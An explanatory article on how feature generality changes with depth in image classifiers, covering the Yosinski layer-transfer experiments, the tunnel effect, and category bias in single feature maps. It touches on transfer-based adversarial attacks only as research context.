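# Transferable features by layer, and category bias in single feature maps of image classifiers

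## What do "transferable feature" and "biased feature map" mean?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "goldfinch" or "fire engine". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass the picture through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one set of number grids into another, until the last layer gives a score for every category. Training sets these computations by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of pictures. A feature is a property of the picture that some part of the trained network responds to, such as a slanted edge or a patch of fur.

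Early layers tend to compute features that would help with almost any visual task, and late layers compute features tied to the categories in the training set. Within a single layer, some features respond to the object in the picture and others to something else. Both facts matter in research on attacks against classifiers, because an attacker who cannot inspect one network can develop an attack on another and hope that it works on both. The literature uses both "transfer" and "bias" in more than one sense.

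### One image through VGG-16

Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman introduced the VGG-16 network in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Its structure is uniform enough to trace by hand, and attack researchers were still using it in 2022.

VGG-16 takes as input a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer holds 64 filters. A filter is a block of weights, always 3 wide and 3 high in VGG-16, and as deep as the stack of grids it is applied to. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* describe how the network slides each filter across the grids and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. For example, a one-row filter with the weights 1, 0 and −1 gives 0 over three pixels of equal brightness.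 Over pixels of brightness 200, 120 and 40 it gives 160, so it detects places where the picture darkens from left to right. Where the picture brightens instead, the result is negative, and the next step, a function named ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero.

The number that remains at a position is an activation. The grid of activations that one filter produces for one image is a feature map, and the filter's slot in the layer's output is a channel. A channel is a fixed part of the network that produces a different feature map for each image. The course notes use "activation map" for feature map, and some papers use "unit" for channel. Because the same weights apply at every position, a feature map effectively shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs.

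VGG-16 has thirteen such convolutional layers in five blocks. A max-pooling step follows each block and keeps the largest activation in every two-by-two group, which halves the width and height of each map. The grid sizes come from the course notes, and the last column is calculated from the sizes of the filters and pooling windows.

| Output of | Size of each map | Channels | Patch of the image behind one activation |
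|---|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 112 × 112 | 64 | 6 × 6 pixels |
| Second pooling | 56 × 56 | 128 | 16 × 16 |
| Third pooling | 28 × 28 | 256 | 44 × 44 |
| Fourth pooling | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100 × 100 |
| Fifth pooling | 7 × 7 | 512 | 212 × 212 |

At the third pooling output, after seven convolutional layers, the photograph has become 256 maps of 28 by 28, or about 200,000 activations. Each activation depends on a patch a fifth as wide as the image, which can fit a wheel or a bird's head but often not the whole car or bird. The patterns can be much more elaborate than edges, because every filter combines all the channels of the layer below. After the fifth pooling, three fully connected layers, in which each value depends on every value in the previous layer, reduce the maps to 1,000 scores. There is one score for each category in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which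 researchers train most networks of this kind.

### Reused features, shared features and attacks that carry over

In machine learning, "transfer" usually means reusing part of a network trained on one task for a second task. An engineer copies the first few layers of the trained network into a new network, then trains the remaining layers on the second task. The engineer can freeze the copied layers, which keeps their weights unchanged, or fine-tune them, which means training them further along with the rest. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) used this practice to define features learned on task A as general to the extent that they also work for task B. They measured the generality of each layer by copying layers between networks trained on different halves of ImageNet.

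A feature is general under this definition only with respect to a pair of tasks, as Yosinski and colleagues stress. A whisker detector would count as general if the second task were telling lynxes from tabbies, but specific if that task were telling lorries from buses.

Reusing a feature means applying what one trained network has learned to a new task. Whether two independently trained networks learn the same feature is a separate question. The best-known example of such agreement is in the first layer, where networks trained on photographs nearly always develop blobs of colour and Gabor filters, which are short runs of light and dark stripes at some angle. According to Yosinski and colleagues, this is so common that practitioners suspect badly chosen settings or a bug when these features are missing. The same features also appear under quite different training objectives, including some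 that use no labels.

Features that many networks learn are often useful for other tasks too, but neither property implies the other. Two networks trained on the same thousand categories may both learn a dog-face detector that is of little help in reading house numbers. One network may also learn a texture filter that would be useful for ten other tasks, even though no other network learns it. The 2014 paper's introduction calls first-layer features general because they turn up everywhere, but its formal definition is based on usefulness for a second task.

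The remaining sense of "transfer" comes from security research. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) traces the phenomenon to papers from 2013 and 2014. The alteration is called the adversarial perturbation. The attacker keeps it small by fixing a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest amount by which any pixel value may change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 10 lets a value of 120 become anything from 110 to 130. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this budget and enforces it by clipping, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest end of it.

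How an attacker finds a harmful perturbation depends on their access to the network. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can use them to calculate which direction of change in each pixel will increase the network's error. A black-box attacker can't calculate this. Some black-box attackers can still send images to the network and study its outputs, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this takes a large number of queries and is likely to alert the owner. In the stricter setting they study, the attacker can't send any queries and doesn't know what data the network was trained on.

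An attacker who cannot inspect the target model, the network they want to fool, can craft the perturbation on a substitute model that they can inspect (a "surrogate" in the survey's vocabulary). They then submit the altered image to the target. If the image fools the target as well, the adversarial example has transferred. Transfer is called cross-model when the substitute and target were trained on the same categories, and cross-domain when they were trained on different images and categories, such as ImageNet for the substitute and bird species for the target.

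This difference affects how transfer is measured. Gu and colleagues say an altered image transfers if, given that the substitute's top-scoring category for it is wrong, the target's is wrong too. Their fooling rate is the share of images fooling the substitute that also fool the target, so if 80 altered images fool the substitute and 20 of those also fool the target, the rate is 25%. This measure works for cross-model transfer but makes little sense across domains. A substitute trained on ImageNet has no category for the exact make and model of a car, so it cannot get the answer wrong in the sense the definition requires.

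Zhang and colleagues instead report the target's accuracy after attack, which is the share of altered test images that the target still classifies correctly. A lower number means a stronger attack, but it has to be compared with the target's accuracy on unaltered images. One of their targets correctly classifies 96.03% of unaltered house-number photographs, while another, which sorts small pictures into 100 categories, is correct on 74.27%. An accuracy of 70% after attack would be a drop of about 26 percentage points for the first target and about 4 for the second.

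One argument for attacking the middle layers of a network involves all three senses of "transfer". Zhang and colleagues write that intermediate layers "presumably extract general features", citing the 2014 layer-transfer paper, and that these features "may share across different models". They start from evidence that features can be reused, infer that different models may share them, and argue that disturbing them in the substitute will therefore also disrupt the target. The argument is reasonable and properly hedged, but each step needs its own evidence. A frozen layer that works well on a second task has features useful for that task, but a network trained from scratch on the same task might have learned different ones. Even if two networks share a feature, the same small change in pixels might not disturb it in both.

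### A preferred category or a missed object

Researchers who call a channel or feature map "biased" may mean that it responds more strongly to certain categories or that it responds in the wrong place. Neither meaning refers to the bias term in a neural network, which is the constant that each filter adds to its output.

Preference for a category has a standard measure. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. For one channel, average the activations over all positions of the feature map, and then average the results over all the test images of each category. Write μ_max for the highest of these category averages and μ_rest for the mean over all the other categories. The class selectivity index is

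selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index equals 0 if the channel is equally active for every category and 1 if it is active for only one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses the same index but adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a channel never activates. It measures activations after ReLU, so no average is negative and the index stays between 0 and 1.

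A channel with a little information about many categories gets a low selectivity score, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge, so a low score does not mean that a channel is uninformative. A high score is not a fault either. Every unit of the output layer has to be selective because each one represents a single category.

A biased feature map, as Zhang and colleagues use the term, is one that is not active where the object is. They ran a photograph from CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 kinds of bird, through a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and showed two of the 256 maps from the third pooling output. One map captures the bird, meaning that it is active where the bird is. They describe the other as "significantly biased". They rely on the picture to show the difference and give no formula or threshold.

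Suppose a layer has two channels, A and B, that each produce a 4-by-4 map, and the photograph shows a bird in the middle four squares with leaves all around it. Channel A's map has 8 in each of the middle squares and 0 elsewhere. Channel B responds to the leaves in the four corners, so its map has 8 in each corner and 0 elsewhere. Only A captures the object, but both maps have the same average, 2.

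If we add photographs of cars and cups, channel A averages 2 for every category, because it responds to any compact shape against a plainer background. Its selectivity is (2 − 2) / (2 + 2) = 0. Channel B responds to leaves, which are common in pictures of birds and rarer elsewhere, so it might average 2 for birds and 0.5 for the rest. Its selectivity would then be (2 − 0.5) / (2 + 0.5) = 0.6, which is fairly selective for birds even though the channel isn't active on the bird at all. A third channel that responded to beaks, and so was active on the bird, could also score 0.6, because the index starts by averaging over positions, which discards the location.

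The two kinds of bias may still be connected. A channel tuned to dog fur has little to respond to in a photograph of an aeroplane, and any activity it does show could fall on background that happens to look furry. If so, selectivity for the old categories would cause the channel to miss objects from new ones. This causal explanation is a conjecture and needs separate evidence.

An attack on an intermediate layer searches for a perturbation that moves the activations of one chosen layer of the substitute, the attacked layer, away from their values for the original image. It can do this without category labels, which makes it a natural choice against a target whose categories the attacker does not know. But whether the attack transfers depends on which layer it disturbs, and which maps within that layer. If the layer is too near the output, the attack may disturb features that matter only for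 the substitute's own categories. The choice among the 256 maps matters too, since changing a map that responds to leaves may have no effect on a target that identifies birds by their heads.

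## How does feature generality change with depth?

Researchers usually cite a 2014 experiment by Yosinski and colleagues for the claim that features become less general with depth. The first layer's filters are nearly universal and each of the last layer's outputs stands for one category, so features have to change from general to specific somewhere in between. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to find out where this happens, and whether at one layer or gradually over several.

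### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

They worked with AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. It has eight layers: five convolutional ones, then three fully connected ones, the last of which produces the category scores. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained one AlexNet on each group. Such a network correctly classified 62.5% of held-out images from its own 500 categories, and this is the baseline for the rest of the experiment. (An AlexNet trained on all 1,000 categories managed only 57.5%, but it had twice as many categories to confuse.)

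To test layer 3, for example, they copied the first three layers of the A network into a new network and froze them. They gave the other five layers random starting weights and trained them on B. If the new network classifies B's images as well as the baseline does, the features learned on A work as well for B as B's own, which makes them general for this pair of tasks under the paper's definition. They repeated the procedure for every cut from layer 1 to layer 7, both from A to B and from B to A. Layer 8 is not worth testing because a network that keeps A's output layer has no outputs for B's categories.

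The new network could do worse than the baseline because some of its layers come from a different task, or because its lower and upper parts did not train together. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the copied features are specific to A.

The experiment therefore needs a control. Yosinski and colleagues copied the first three layers of the B network, froze them, and trained the upper five layers on B again from random weights. They call this a "selffer" network. None of its layers were trained on another task, so any drop in performance must come from splitting the network and retraining the upper layers.

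A selffer network could in principle always match the baseline, because its frozen layers come from a network that scored 62.5%, and putting back that network's original upper layers would give the same score. When a selffer network falls short, its frozen features still contain the information needed to match the baseline, but training has failed to find upper layers as good as the originals.

### Layer by layer

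The table gives the results for frozen layers, with every loss measured against the 62.5% baseline.

| Layers copied and frozen | Retrained on the same categories (control) | Retrained on the other 500 categories | Main cause of the loss on the other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No loss | Almost none | |
| 1 to 2 | No loss | Almost none | |
| 1 to 3 | Some loss | Slight loss | Lost co-adaptation |
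| 1 to 4 | Clear loss | Larger loss | Lost co-adaptation |
| 1 to 5 | Clear loss | Larger loss | Lost co-adaptation |
| 1 to 6 | Nearly back to baseline | Larger loss | Specificity |
| 1 to 7 | Nearly back to baseline | About 8 percentage points | Specificity |

Layer 1 was expected to be general. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018), which applies the same protocol and control outside image recognition, describes the generality of layer 2 as a new finding.

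In the control experiment, the lower layers of a trained network are kept fixed and the upper layers are retrained on the same task. Surprisingly, the network does worse than the original when the split falls in the middle, and worst when it falls around layers 4 and 5. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to fragile co-adaptation, in which features in neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other in ways that the upper layers could not relearn alone.

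Suppose one channel in layer 4 responds to fur plus overall brightness, and another responds to brightness alone. Layer 5 can isolate fur by subtracting the second channel from the first. The network learned this arrangement while both layers were training together. If an engineer freezes layer 4 and retrains layer 5 from random weights, the subtraction is still possible, but training has to find it again among hundreds of channels, along with many other arrangements that are probably more complicated. The retrained layer may therefore perform worse than the original.

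The problem almost disappears near the top of the network. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that training easily finds a good solution when only one or two layers are left to relearn. They don't explain in the same detail why the problem doesn't affect the bottom two layers. Perhaps the features there are simple enough that the many layers above can build on them from any starting point.

The control lets us divide the loss on a new task into two parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained normally on the new task scores 62.5%, the control with four frozen layers scores 59.5%, and the network with four frozen layers from the other task scores 57.5%. Of the total loss of 5 points, cutting and retraining account for 3, since the control loses that much without a change of task. The remaining 2 measure how specific the features are to the other task. In the real results, lost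 co-adaptation accounts for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specificity accounts for most of it at layers 6 and 7.

This division assumes that cutting between the lower and upper layers reduces performance by the same amount in both networks. That is plausible when A and B are random halves of one dataset, but the experiment can't test it, because A's lower layers were never trained together with upper layers on B.

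Later work supports the existence of co-adaptation. In *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization*, Sato, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) separated the convolutional and fully connected parts of networks and retrained the fully connected part from scratch on the same images. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 categories. For every joint training method they tried, the retrained network was less accurate than the original. One method was dropout, which switches off random activations during training and which its inventors proposed partly as a remedy for co-adaptation. The dropout comparison is a little unfair because the retrained part was smaller than the one it replaced. Yosinski and colleagues had also used dropout in their fully connected layers, and it did not prevent the dip in accuracy at the middle layers.

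Sato and colleagues also trained convolutional layers with a constantly changing set of weak, randomly initialized classifiers, so that the features could not adapt to any one of them. On CIFAR-10, they then retrained the fully connected part on ten images, one per category, and got an average error of 14.45%. Features from ordinary joint training with dropout gave 14.95% even when the retraining used all 50,000 images. So features trained without a fixed classifier lose little when they are attached to a new one, as expected if joint training causes the fragility.

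### When the two tasks have less in common

A random split makes A and B rather similar. ImageNet has 13 categories in the cat family, from tabby to cheetah, and each half gets six or seven of them on average. A network trained on A has therefore learned features that help classify B's cats, even at high layers.

For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into man-made and natural groups. When a reviewer objected that this split was a manual decision, they replied that ImageNet's own hierarchy of categories left them little choice. Its "artifact" branch contains 522 categories and its "organism" branch 410, and they found no other pair of large branches without overlap. They assigned the remaining 68 categories by hand, putting pizza and cups in the man-made group and strawberries and volcanoes in the natural group. The final man-made group had 551 categories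 and the natural group had 449.

With the first seven layers frozen, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when features were transferred between the man-made and natural groups, compared with about 8 between random halves. Yosinski and colleagues subtract each target task's own baseline because networks trained on the natural categories score higher to begin with, either because there are fewer categories or because those categories are easier to tell apart. The gap between the two kinds of split also widens as more layers are frozen. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* takes the man-made and natural result to mean that only the first layer can be frozen without harm. For random halves, the first two layers could be frozen safely.

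Yosinski and colleagues report no selffer controls for this split, so the 25-point loss can't be divided as before. In the random split, however, the control had almost returned to the baseline by layer 7. If the same is true here, nearly all of the loss at that layer comes from specificity. This reasoning doesn't work at layers 4 and 5, where the share of the loss due to lost co-adaptation is unknown. One can still compare the two curves. If cutting the network lowers accuracy by about the same amount in both splits, any extra loss for the dissimilar groups comes from the greater distance between the tasks.

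The man-made and natural categories are about as different as two halves of ImageNet can be, but the distance is still modest because both halves consist of photographs from one collection. Moving from ImageNet to satellite pictures or medical scans would change much more than the categories, and the 25 points don't measure the resulting loss.

### Random filters

Early layers might look general in these curves merely because so much of the network is left to compensate for them. When only layer 1 is frozen, seven layers remain free to learn and might make up for almost any first layer, whereas when seven layers are frozen, only the final scoring layer can adapt.

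For comparison, Yosinski and colleagues left the first n layers at random values instead of copying them from a trained network, and trained only the layers above. Accuracy dropped quickly with one random layer and again with two, even though the remaining six or seven layers could still learn. Filters learned on the other half of ImageNet barely reduced accuracy in the same positions. This shows that the upper layers can't compensate for arbitrary filters below them, and that trained early filters are useful for both tasks. Filters from the distant task also did better than random ones.

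With three or more random layers, accuracy fell to near chance, which for 500 categories is 0.2%. This part of the result is less reliable because, according to a footnote in the paper, training failed to converge in the network with three random layers, and other settings might have worked much better. In a supplementary experiment, Yosinski and colleagues trained AlexNet on reduced versions of ImageNet. Networks given between 5 and 100 images per category scored about 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories, while networks given one or two images per category scored about 0.4%. More data can't have made the task harder, and they attribute these failures to poor convergence. Chance-level accuracy in this setup may therefore reflect failed training rather than useless features.

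The random-filter result also seemed to contradict earlier work. In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues reported that random filters performed almost as well as learned ones, in networks with two or three learned layers and on a much smaller collection of images. Yosinski and colleagues list several differences that could explain the disagreement, including network depth and the function applied after each filter. They also suggest that the trained networks in the earlier study had overfitted, or learned peculiarities of a small training set, which would have made random filters look better by comparison. They used the reduced datasets to check this idea. Going from 1,000 to 1,300 images per category raised AlexNet's accuracy only from 54.1% to 55.2%, which suggests that AlexNet overfits little on the full ImageNet.

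*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reports that a residual network can stay accurate even when some of its blocks keep their random starting weights. Residual networks are a later design in which each block adds its output to its input.

### Letting the copied layers learn

Yosinski and colleagues also fine-tuned the copied layers instead of freezing them. In the control networks, this removed the dip in accuracy at the middle layers, as one would expect if the dip came from freezing one of two co-adapted layers while retraining the other.

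After fine-tuning, networks with layers from the other task outperformed networks trained only on the target task. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points over all cuts and 2.1 points when at least five layers came from the other task. Engineers had mainly used transfer to cope with small datasets, but here the target task had 645,000 images of its own.

Longer training can't explain much of this gain. The fine-tuned transferred networks trained for 450,000 steps on each half of the data, twice as many in total as the baseline. But fine-tuned control networks trained for just as many steps, all on the same half, and the transferred networks still beat them by 1.4 points on average, or 1.7 with at least five copied layers. The transferred networks had learned from about twice as many different photographs, and Yosinski and colleagues think the effects of having seen the first dataset linger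 through retraining.

The results are averaged over several cuts because each network took about nine and a half days to train on one graphics processor, which left few results for any single layer. The paper argues that the small number of results matters less than it seems, because cuts at layers 5, 6 and 7 gave almost identical gains despite different random starting weights.

Specific features can still be a good starting point for training. The transferred network scored 8 points below the baseline when its seven copied layers were frozen, but above the baseline when they were fine-tuned. Fine-tuned accuracy alone may therefore be very weak evidence of how general the copied features were.

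It is also unclear how far the gain extends, because Yosinski and colleagues fine-tuned only between random halves. The survey *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) notes that they ran no fine-tuning experiment for the less related groups. Starting from poorly matched weights can even hurt performance. In *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026), a small residual network gained 2.40 points on CIFAR-10 when it started from ImageNet weights but lost 0.97 points when it started from weights trained on handwritten digits.

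### How far the result can be stretched

How general a layer's features are depends on the pair of tasks being compared. Freezing seven layers of AlexNet lowers accuracy by 8 points for one pair and 25 for another. "Layer 7 is specific" is therefore a claim about particular tasks, though people who repeat it usually don't name them.

The method also gives one accuracy figure for a whole stack of layers, so it can't identify which feature maps within a layer are general. If half the channels in layer 5 served every task and the other half only recognised dogs, the accuracy after retraining would reflect both groups, and the new upper layers could learn to ignore the dog channels. Accuracy could therefore drop only slightly even if many of the layer's channels were useless for the new task.

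The numbers also come from a single architecture, AlexNet, and there is reason to expect different ones from residual networks. In AlexNet, each layer replaces the output of the layer below, so simple features are in the lower layers and complex ones in the higher layers. In a residual network, each block adds to the output of the previous block, so simple and complex features can be spread over many layers. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) offers this explanation for its finding that retraining a missing section was easier in ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, than in AlexNet, and depended less on where the section was. Both the dip in the middle and the position of the change from general to specific could therefore be partly due to AlexNet's architecture.

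Research on attacks mostly uses the simple version of the result. Zhang and colleagues cite it for the generality of intermediate layers, and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) refers to a "general-to-specific theory" in explaining why some layers are better to attack than others. Neither separates specificity from co-adaptation, but the difference is important for an attacker. An attack on an intermediate layer leaves the substitute model whole and retrains nothing, so it avoids the loss caused by separating co-adapted layers. Treating the whole mid-network loss as specificity therefore underrates the middle layers. For two random halves of ImageNet, most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 came from separating co-adapted layers, and the features were more general than the raw accuracy suggests.

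## Does the pattern hold in later networks?

Some later researchers repeated the 2014 experiment in other fields. Others tested each layer of a trained network with a very simple classifier, which takes less computation. Their results are mostly consistent for the earliest layers but differ on how far up the network features stay general and on what makes the late layers less useful for new tasks.

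### Frozen layers outside photography

*Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* used the frozen-layer protocol on networks that calculate the electric potential at any point in a square containing a small charge. Moving the charge changes the task. The networks had four fully connected hidden layers of equal width. The donor networks learned the potential for a charge at the centre. The recipients kept some of the donors' layers frozen and learned the potential for a charge 60% of the way to one edge.

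Generality also falls with depth in these networks. They have no categories, so the paper compares losses instead of accuracies. The loss is the error that training tries to minimise. Dividing the transferred network's loss by the control's gives a ratio of 1 if the frozen layers are perfectly general. With one or two frozen layers the ratio was roughly 5, but the paper counts these layers as general because the ratio varied so much between runs. With three frozen layers it was about 64 in networks 8 units wide but only 18 in networks 16 units wide. With all four frozen it was around 100,000.

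Radar images are a harder test because they record radio echoes and look little like photographs. In *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, Huang, Pan and Lei (2019) trained networks to distinguish three types of cargo ship on only 300 images. They used AlexNet's five convolutional layers without its large fully connected layers. Trained from scratch, this network classified 84.4% of the test images correctly. The table gives its percentage accuracy when its first layers were copied from a network trained on another task and then frozen.

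| Source of the frozen layers | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 89.0 | 85.8 | 84.7 | 85.8 | 77.7 |
| Radar images of land cover | 89.7 | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 85.3 |
| Radar images of military vehicles | 90.2 | 90.8 | 88.6 | 87.6 | 85.1 |

Huang and colleagues call a layer general if the network with frozen layers beats the one trained from scratch. This test is much easier to pass than the 2014 one, whose baseline had plenty of training images. A network that reuses layers trained on a large dataset can beat one trained from scratch on 300 ships, even if those layers are partly specialised. By this standard the ImageNet features are general up to layer 4, although the paper describes them as quite specific from layer 2 onwards.

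The test set has only 346 images, so each one changes accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and a gap of one or two points means little. The 11-point fall between one and five frozen ImageNet layers is too large to dismiss as noise. Lost co-adaptation doesn't explain it either, because accuracy barely changed when Huang and colleagues froze layers trained on the ship images and retrained the rest.

They also trained one network on ImageNet, then on land cover, then on vehicles, before freezing its layers for the ships. With four layers frozen, the extra training raised accuracy from 85.8%, the result for ImageNet alone, to 90.2%. With five frozen, it lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 74.9%. The extra training made the middle layers more useful for ships and, if anything, the top layer less useful.

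### Testing each layer with a linear probe

The frozen-layer protocol takes a lot of computation because every cut requires training most of a network again. Linear probing leaves the network unchanged and trains one linear classifier on the output of a chosen layer. A linear classifier computes each category's score by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the results and a constant. At the third pooling output of VGG-16, for example, averaging each feature map gives 256 numbers, so a probe for ten categories needs 2,560 weights and ten constants. Training and testing a probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

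A probe can use only the information that a weighted sum can extract. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to the colour orange. A probe can find tigers by adding the two, since tigers score high on both. It can't find things that are "striped or orange, but not both", even though the two channels contain the information needed.

For this reason, probe accuracy and frozen-layer accuracy can't be interpreted in the same way. In the 2014 experiment, several new layers could build on the frozen ones, so frozen edge detectors did no harm. A probe on the first layer has to recognise objects directly from edges and colours, so it will do badly on almost any task. Probe accuracy on a new task therefore normally rises through the early layers, even though those layers are general. If it later falls while accuracy on the original task keeps rising, the late layers are discarding information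 needed for the new task.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found this decline in every kind of network they tried. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs and residual networks on datasets of small images, and first probed each layer on the categories the network had learned. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. In a 34-layer residual network, the probe reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 20 and 98% at layer 29.

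The tunnel layers compress the activations. In the VGG, the numerical rank of the activations fell to about the number of categories. Numerical rank counts the independent directions in which the activations vary by more than a negligible amount. Pictures from the same category moved closer together, and the centres of different categories moved apart. This makes the original task easy, but if all dogs end up at nearly the same point, no probe can separate terriers from spaniels.

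Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and probed them on ten categories from CIFAR-100 to see how compression affects performance on a new task. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell from there on.

Where the tunnel starts depends on how difficult the task is for the network. In fully connected networks of different depths, it always started at layer 4, so adding layers only lengthened the tunnel. Training on more categories moved the start to a later layer. In the VGG, training on more images without adding categories made no difference. The tunnel started at layer 7 on both CIFAR-10 and the larger CINIC-10, which also has ten categories.

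Accuracy dropped badly when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, so the tunnel is not idle. To test whether it is tied to particular categories, they trained a VGG on five of CIFAR-10's categories and then on the other five, saving the extractor and tunnel after each stage. On the first five categories, the first extractor scored 92.0% with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the second tunnel. In this network, at least, the late layers seem to compress whatever reaches them. They hurt transfer even though they are not specific to the categories they learned from.

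### Where the tunnel weakens or disappears

All of those images were 32 pixels wide, and most of the networks learned only ten categories. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), Harun, Lee and colleagues suspected that the small images and few categories made the tunnel look more universal than it is. They trained 64 networks under varied conditions, mostly on 100 categories of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes.

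For each new dataset they found the layer with the highest probe accuracy, a_max, and compared it with the accuracy at the layer just before the output, a_last:

share retained = 100 × a_last / a_max

If the best layer gives 60% and the last gives 45%, the network retains 75% of its best performance. Harun and colleagues say a network has a strong tunnel if it retains less than 80%, and no tunnel if it retains at least 95%. Based on averages over eight new datasets, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel, 13 had a medium one, 8 had a weak one, and 4 had none.

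They then compared networks in pairs to see which conditions mattered.

| Change | Share retained before | Share retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random cropping and flipping of training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Use an 11-layer VGG instead of a 17-layer one | 69.4% | 89.2% |
| Remove the first two pooling steps, for 32-pixel images | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Use 3 × 3 instead of 7 × 7 filters in the first layer | 66.7% | 76.7% |

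The last row is a less controlled comparison than the others because a VGG and a residual network differ in more than their first filters.

In a statistical model that considered all the variables together, the number of categories had the largest effect on the share retained. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, going from 10 categories to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel. Going from 100 to 700 images per category changed little. This agrees with the CINIC-10 result, and it makes sense if a network compresses its activations to the distinctions its task requires. A network that has to separate 100 categories must keep more distinctions, and some of them will be useful elsewhere.

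Higher resolution also helped, though it had little effect on the share retained. In one 17-layer VGG, the tunnel ran from layer 9 to layer 16 with 32-pixel images but started only at layer 13 with 224-pixel ones. The 32-pixel network also shows a problem with the earlier definition of a tunnel, because its probes reached 95% of the final accuracy on the original categories only at layer 14, five layers after accuracy on new datasets had started to fall.

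Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used networks that other researchers had trained on all of ImageNet. Four were vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and combine information from all the patches at each layer, instead of sliding filters across the image. Three of those four had learned without category labels. Six of the eight networks showed no tunnel, and the other two, both versions of the residual network ResNet-50, showed a weak one. Whether a network was convolutional or a transformer mattered less than any other variable in the statistical model. Harun and colleagues conclude that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training images until it takes up the whole network.

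They also repeated the tunnel swap and got the opposite result. Their residual network learned 50 ImageNet categories and then another 50. Replacing the first tunnel with the second cut accuracy on the first 50 from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% with large ones, so these late layers had learned something particular to their categories. The two experiments differ in architecture, dataset and number of categories, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Perhaps almost any compression is enough when there are only five categories to separate.

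### What the training loss does to the last layers

Specificity in the late layers also depends on the loss, and one network can be much more specific than another without being any better at its original task. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 77.0%, but its features were the best for linear classifiers on most of the eight other datasets. Cosine softmax, a variant, reached 77.9% on ImageNet, but the accuracy of linear classifiers at recognising car models fell from 60.3% to 36.7%. Squared error gave 77.2% on ImageNet and 15.3% on car models.

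The explanation again involves compression. Kornblith and colleagues measured how tightly each network packs its categories at the layer before the output:

class separation = 1 − (average distance within a category) / (average distance overall)

A value of 0 means two images from one category are no closer than any other two, and a value of 1 means they coincide. The standard loss gave 0.35, cosine softmax 0.64 and squared error 0.85. Across the losses, higher separation went with worse transfer (rank correlation −0.93).

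Varying only the temperature of cosine softmax gives a cleaner comparison. Networks with temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08 both reached 77.6% accuracy on ImageNet. The higher temperature compressed the features more, raising separation from 0.56 to 0.77, and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

Kornblith and colleagues compared the activations of networks trained with different losses and found consistent differences only in the last third of the layers. Networks trained with the standard loss and with cosine softmax both reached 91.3% on the car dataset after fine-tuning of every layer. The loss mostly affects layers that fine-tuning will change, so its effect shows up when the features are frozen.

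High separation isn't always harmful. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, networks with slightly more separation did slightly better, and Kornblith and colleagues point out that 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet categories. Harun and colleagues used the same dataset as one of their eight tests for tunnels, so some of the late-layer generality they found in ImageNet networks may come from categories those networks were trained on.

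### Encoders trained without categories

If category labels caused the decline in late layers, networks trained without them shouldn't show it. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Perception Encoder* on three large vision transformers trained without a fixed list of categories. DINOv2 learned from images alone, AIMv2 learned to produce captions, and their own Perception Encoder learned to match images with the right captions (contrastive training). They froze each encoder and tested its layers one by one on classification, questions about images, object detection, depth estimation and tracking. For these tests they trained add-on networks larger than linear probes, including a language model for the questions.

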